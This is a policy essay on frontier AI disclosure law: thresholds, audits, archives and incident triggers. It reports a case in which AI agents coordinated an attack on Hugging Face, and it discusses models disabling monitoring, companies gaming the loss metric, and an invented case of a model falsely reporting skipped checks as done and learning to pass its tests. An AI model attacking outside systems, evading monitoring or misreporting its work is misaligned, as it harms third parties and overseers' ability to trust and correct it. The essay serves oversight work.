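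The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Companies were also competing hard to release better models, which is reason enough to drop a promise to stop, and the institute's finding does not show when or why each company made its change. The 30-day rule should make later cases easier to study, because researchers can compare the dated versions and read each justification. American agencies, by contrast, often overwrote their old inventory entries without explanation.

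The attack also changed OpenAI's public position on the law. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened, but this is not yet a change in practice.

### Measurement by outsiders

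All the duties described so far rely on the developer's own account. Outsiders can instead test the models or examine the company. Much of the detail about the Hugging Face attack came from this kind of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and published a report in late August. They found, for instance, that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

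The report also shows that a company can limit an investigation it has invited. OpenAI restricted the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They could describe the models' behavior in great detail, but at OpenAI's request they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and corrected the problem.

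Outsiders need less permission to test a model after its release. Anyone who can buy access can give several companies' models the same tasks and count how often each one cheats, refuses or causes damage. Companies' own reports are not comparable in this way, because each developer chooses its tests and how to describe them. Outsiders can seldom test public-sector AI without the agency's help. A developer that knows outsiders will repeat the tests has less to gain from an optimistic system card.

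Such tests can miss the most dangerous period, however. The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released, and they were running without their usual filters, a combination no customer could have observed. A test of the finished product also reveals little about how the company supervises its experiments, because it measures only the model's behaviour. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. Neither a risk summary nor a test of a released model would necessarily show this.

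## Which design choices should carry over to frontier disclosure rules

California's law has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has measured how it affects the companies it covers. Lawmakers who want to improve or copy it have to borrow from older disclosure rules, and frontier AI lacks some of the conditions that made those rules work.

### Where the analogy fails

Diners in Los Angeles saw a restaurant's grade in the window and could eat elsewhere. A firm that pays for a coding model sees whether the code runs, but seldom sees the harms that frontier laws address. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which was not a customer in it, and one of the models involved was not yet on sale. Fracking is the closest of the older cases, because the damage reached people downstream and researchers had to measure it themselves.

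The national study of water reports drew on 46,900 suppliers, but only a few companies train the most capable models. The same laws cover almost all of them, so researchers will have no exempt group for comparison. With so few companies, though, a single office could read every frontier filing in full, which no city could do for every employer.

Some facts about frontier AI are also dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model broke into a network might help someone repeat the attack, a risk that restaurant hygiene grades don't carry.

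The older rules mostly supplemented legal limits, such as the maximum level of a contaminant in drinking water, but SB 53 sets no such limits. Weil and colleagues point out that a ban can be the better tool when people would respond unevenly to information and leave an unacceptable hazard in place, as with mercury in food. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be a similar case, since it would also endanger people who had never read the safety report. A disclosure rule can alert a government to such a model, but someone still has to decide whether the company may release it.

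### Who decides what the duty covers

Deployers who decide for themselves how a disclosure rule applies to them can easily conclude that they are exempt, as nearly all the surveyed New York employers did, or move a system into a category with fewer questions, as some American agencies did.

Frontier developers have similar freedom because only they know how much computing power they used. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. California requires a transparency report only for models above that threshold. A company can therefore release one of the strongest models in the world without having to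 publish a transparency report on it, though it may choose to.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals' because it believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the higher threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Lowering the compute threshold would probably not have been enough, because the attack also did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident.

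A lower threshold would also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes computing power as an increasingly unreliable guide to what a model can do and recommends reviewing any threshold periodically. A compute threshold is still useful as one test among several, because a company can calculate a model's computing power before training begins but can't know its test scores until the model exists.

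Disclosure rules should cover every model a large developer uses or releases unless the developer persuades the regulator to exempt it. This applies the approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define the work that makes AI more capable so that governments or companies could restrict the computing power that goes into it. They wanted a definition that would hold up when companies relabel their work, and they preferred to count too much rather than too little.

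Such a rule could send the regulator too many reports on trivial models, though the $500 million revenue threshold already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. The regulator could also exclude whole classes of models, such as small translation models, in a published decision that outsiders can dispute.

### Signed statements and the price of a false one

Requiring a company with nothing in scope to say so each year, in a statement signed by a named executive, would reduce null compliance by replacing silence with a claim that someone could prove false.

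Such statements can easily become boilerplate, as the US Justice Department's justifications did. The form should therefore require facts instead of a conclusion: the largest training run of the year, the number of models in internal use, and the number of times a model reached an outside system without permission, even if zero. Companies keep training figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a drawback. Companies could give exact figures to the regulator and a range to the public.

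A false statement also has to cost more than an honest one. Suppose that reporting a problem would delay a release and cost a company $50 million. If the company hides the problem instead, it has a chance *q* of being caught and paying a fine *F*, so hiding is cheaper on average whenever *q* × *F* is less than $50 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so hiding is cheaper there even if the company is certain to be caught. The EU's rate is 3% of turnover, so a company with $20 billion in turnover would owe $600 million, and reporting becomes cheaper once *q* passes about 8%. This example leaves out lawsuits and lost trust, which might cost a large company more than either fine.

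Higher penalties could also make disclosures vaguer, because the safest disclosure, legally, is one that nobody can disprove. That is another reason to require numbers and to treat a blank as a violation. The law should also give companies some protection for candour, which New York's hiring law does not. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could block its victims' lawsuits by disclosing the harm early. A narrower protection would stop the regulator from fining a company solely for the bad news in an honest and timely report, but would leave everyone else free to sue.

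### An archive that keeps old versions

Frontier developers publish their frameworks and reports on their own websites, so a reader who wants to see what changed has to collect and compare each company's versions. Old versions can also disappear, as happened when American agencies and some New York employers replaced their earlier disclosures.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that the company had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In a state archive with a permanent identifier for every model, a missing assessment would appear as an empty field on the day of release, and nobody would need to go looking for it.

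An official archive would be useful even though volunteers already save copies of companies' web pages, because they save only the pages they think of saving, and a saved copy is not a filing that the company has certified as complete. An archive would also make it safer to revise the form. Weil and colleagues warn that disclosure systems erode if they do not keep up with markets and science, and AI changes faster than most subjects. The archive should keep retired questions and their answers visible beside the new ones, which the American inventory does not do.

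### Checks by someone with access to the system

Federal inspectors wrote the mine safety records, but New York's employers choose their own auditors, and the state's review found that this worked poorly. Readers of a frontier safety report are less able to verify it than the officials who checked those audits, because the most important tests often involve a model that nobody outside the company can use.

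Auditors should have a legal right of access to the model, the test records and the staff. The company should not be able to limit the dates or the questions, as OpenAI did when outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has proposed a similar arrangement, in which third-party auditors would work inside the labs to verify figures on unreleased models.

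Few people are qualified to audit AI developers, and they move between auditing jobs and jobs at the developers. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, for example, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A state could reduce conflicts of interest by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a levy on the companies, and barring them for a time from working for a developer they have audited. It would still have to compete with the labs' salaries, so an audit law might produce weak audits for several years.

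### A decision to attach to and a reader who can act

Disclosure has more force when companies cannot launch without it, as in China. Pi and colleagues therefore describe the Chinese register more as pre-market approval than as a transparency measure. California requires a report at release, but the release can go ahead even if the report is late or lacks detail.

A stronger rule would make a complete filing a condition of release. The regulator could check only that every field has an answer and that the auditor has signed. Critics would call this licensing, and they would be right if officials could also refuse a model because they disliked the results. Government buyers could apply the same completeness check when they purchase access, which needs no new power over private sales.

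Companies also use models internally before release, so internal use needs its own disclosure deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The disclosure could be due during that wait.

Each fact should then go to someone who can act on it. The division below would also keep dangerous details out of public view.

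| Fact | Reader | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's commitments and how it has changed them | Journalists and watchdog groups | Compare versions and complain to the attorney general |
| How often the model misbehaves, and in which tasks | Business customers and insurers | Restrict its use, choose a rival, raise a premium |
| Full test results and methods | Auditors with access to the model | Repeat the tests and refuse to sign |
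| The flaw a model used to break into a system | The software's maker and the cybersecurity agency | Repair it |
| Attacks, escapes and attempts to switch off monitoring | The emergency office and the attorney general | Warn others and open an investigation |

Companies and officials may push everything into the confidential rows, until the public sees as little as it does in China. To prevent that, the archive should list every confidential filing by date and subject, and the regulator should publish each one after a fixed period unless it explains in writing why the contents are still dangerous.

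### Events as well as dates

Investors reacted when American mining companies announced "imminent danger" orders within days of receiving them. A yearly report would have made the same orders harder to notice among many other facts. California also requires urgent reports, but its definitions left out the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's law did cover the attack but may not cover future incidents.

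A disclosure trigger based on what the model did would be more reliable than one based on the harm that resulted. A model that reaches an outside system without permission, or disables its monitoring, has shown a dangerous ability even if it was caught in time. The company knows about that conduct first and can describe it before anyone has assessed the damage.

Requiring a report for every breach could produce too many to read. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of a million test runs, the company would have to file 10,000 reports. Companies should therefore have to report urgently only the events that affect real systems or people outside the test, and they can give the rate of the others in a quarterly report. The quarterly report should be compulsory even when nothing has happened, so that readers can tell a quiet period from a missing report.

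### A measure that companies can steer

Several of these choices depend on numbers, and organisations manage the numbers others judge them by. A public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to find a good number.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well the company's models predict text and argued that developers should share such a measure. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to guess the next token (a word or part of a word). The measure is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and one that always gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*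 (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help OpenAI's competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

He proposed that developers not cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

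Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

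| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A company under a limit wants its loss to look bad, and it could adjust its training to worsen this figure at almost no cost without weakening the model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

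The figures are not comparable between companies either. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. David Manheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing the figures directly would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing the loss by the number of words would remove this difference, but not the effect of testing on different texts.

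Even a limit that everyone obeyed would not stop progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the capability of open-weight models at constant perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

Kaplan is right that a limit based on loss alone would fail, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan's alternatives are a general capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies could manipulate these too, for instance by making little effort to get a model's best performance in a test. A crude comparison of losses could also have hurt Anthropic, though that does not make Kaplan's figures wrong.

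The exchange did make secret data public. Anthropic published its curve 12 days after OpenAI, though no law required it to. In between, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) had urged Anthropic to publish. Competitors in a small field evidently notice when one of them discloses. But each company measured itself, on its own data and in its own units. A disclosure rule could correct that by having an auditor test every model on the same unpublished text. It would be safest to publish the figure as one fact among several. If a fixed limit on it decides whether a company may continue, the company has a reason to manage the figure, just as surgeons had a reason to turn away high-risk patients.

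### An invented case

Larkmoor, an imaginary developer with a turnover of $20 billion, is three weeks from releasing a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. In 60 of 4,000 test runs (1.5%), the model's reports to testers listed skipped checks as completed. Fixing the problem would delay the release and cost about $50 million.

Under a weak rule, the model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Larkmoor does not have to report on it. If the model were above the threshold, Larkmoor could write that it had tested for deception and considered the remaining risk acceptable, and the few journalists who read the report would have no way to contradict it. The finding that the model deceived its testers is not a reportable incident, because it came from an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The model goes on sale on schedule. Four months later, an accounting firm discovers that the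 model has been confirming reconciliations it never performed, and Larkmoor edits the web page.

A strong rule covers the model because Larkmoor is a large developer and the regulator has not exempted it. Before release, Larkmoor has to file a report, signed by its chief executive, that gives the number of test runs, the number of deceptions, the conditions in which they happened and what Larkmoor changed in response. It does not have to file an urgent report, because the deception affected nobody outside the test. An auditor then runs 3,000 tests that Larkmoor has never seen and finds 90 deceptions, or 3%.

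Larkmoor postpones the release and retrains the model. The rate falls to 0.2% on Larkmoor's own tests but only to 2% on the auditor's, which suggests that the model has mostly learned to pass the tests it was trained on. Without the auditor, Larkmoor might have filed the lower figure in good faith. Larkmoor adds software that compares the model's claims with a log of what the model did, and files both rates. The regulator receives the test questions and keeps them secret so that the auditor can reuse them. The accounting firm sees the 2% in the public archive and keeps an employee on reconciliations.

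Neither rule sets a rate at which Larkmoor must withhold the model. Under the strong rule, Larkmoor could still have released the model at 3% if it published the figure. A legislature that finds 3% unacceptable would have to set a limit.
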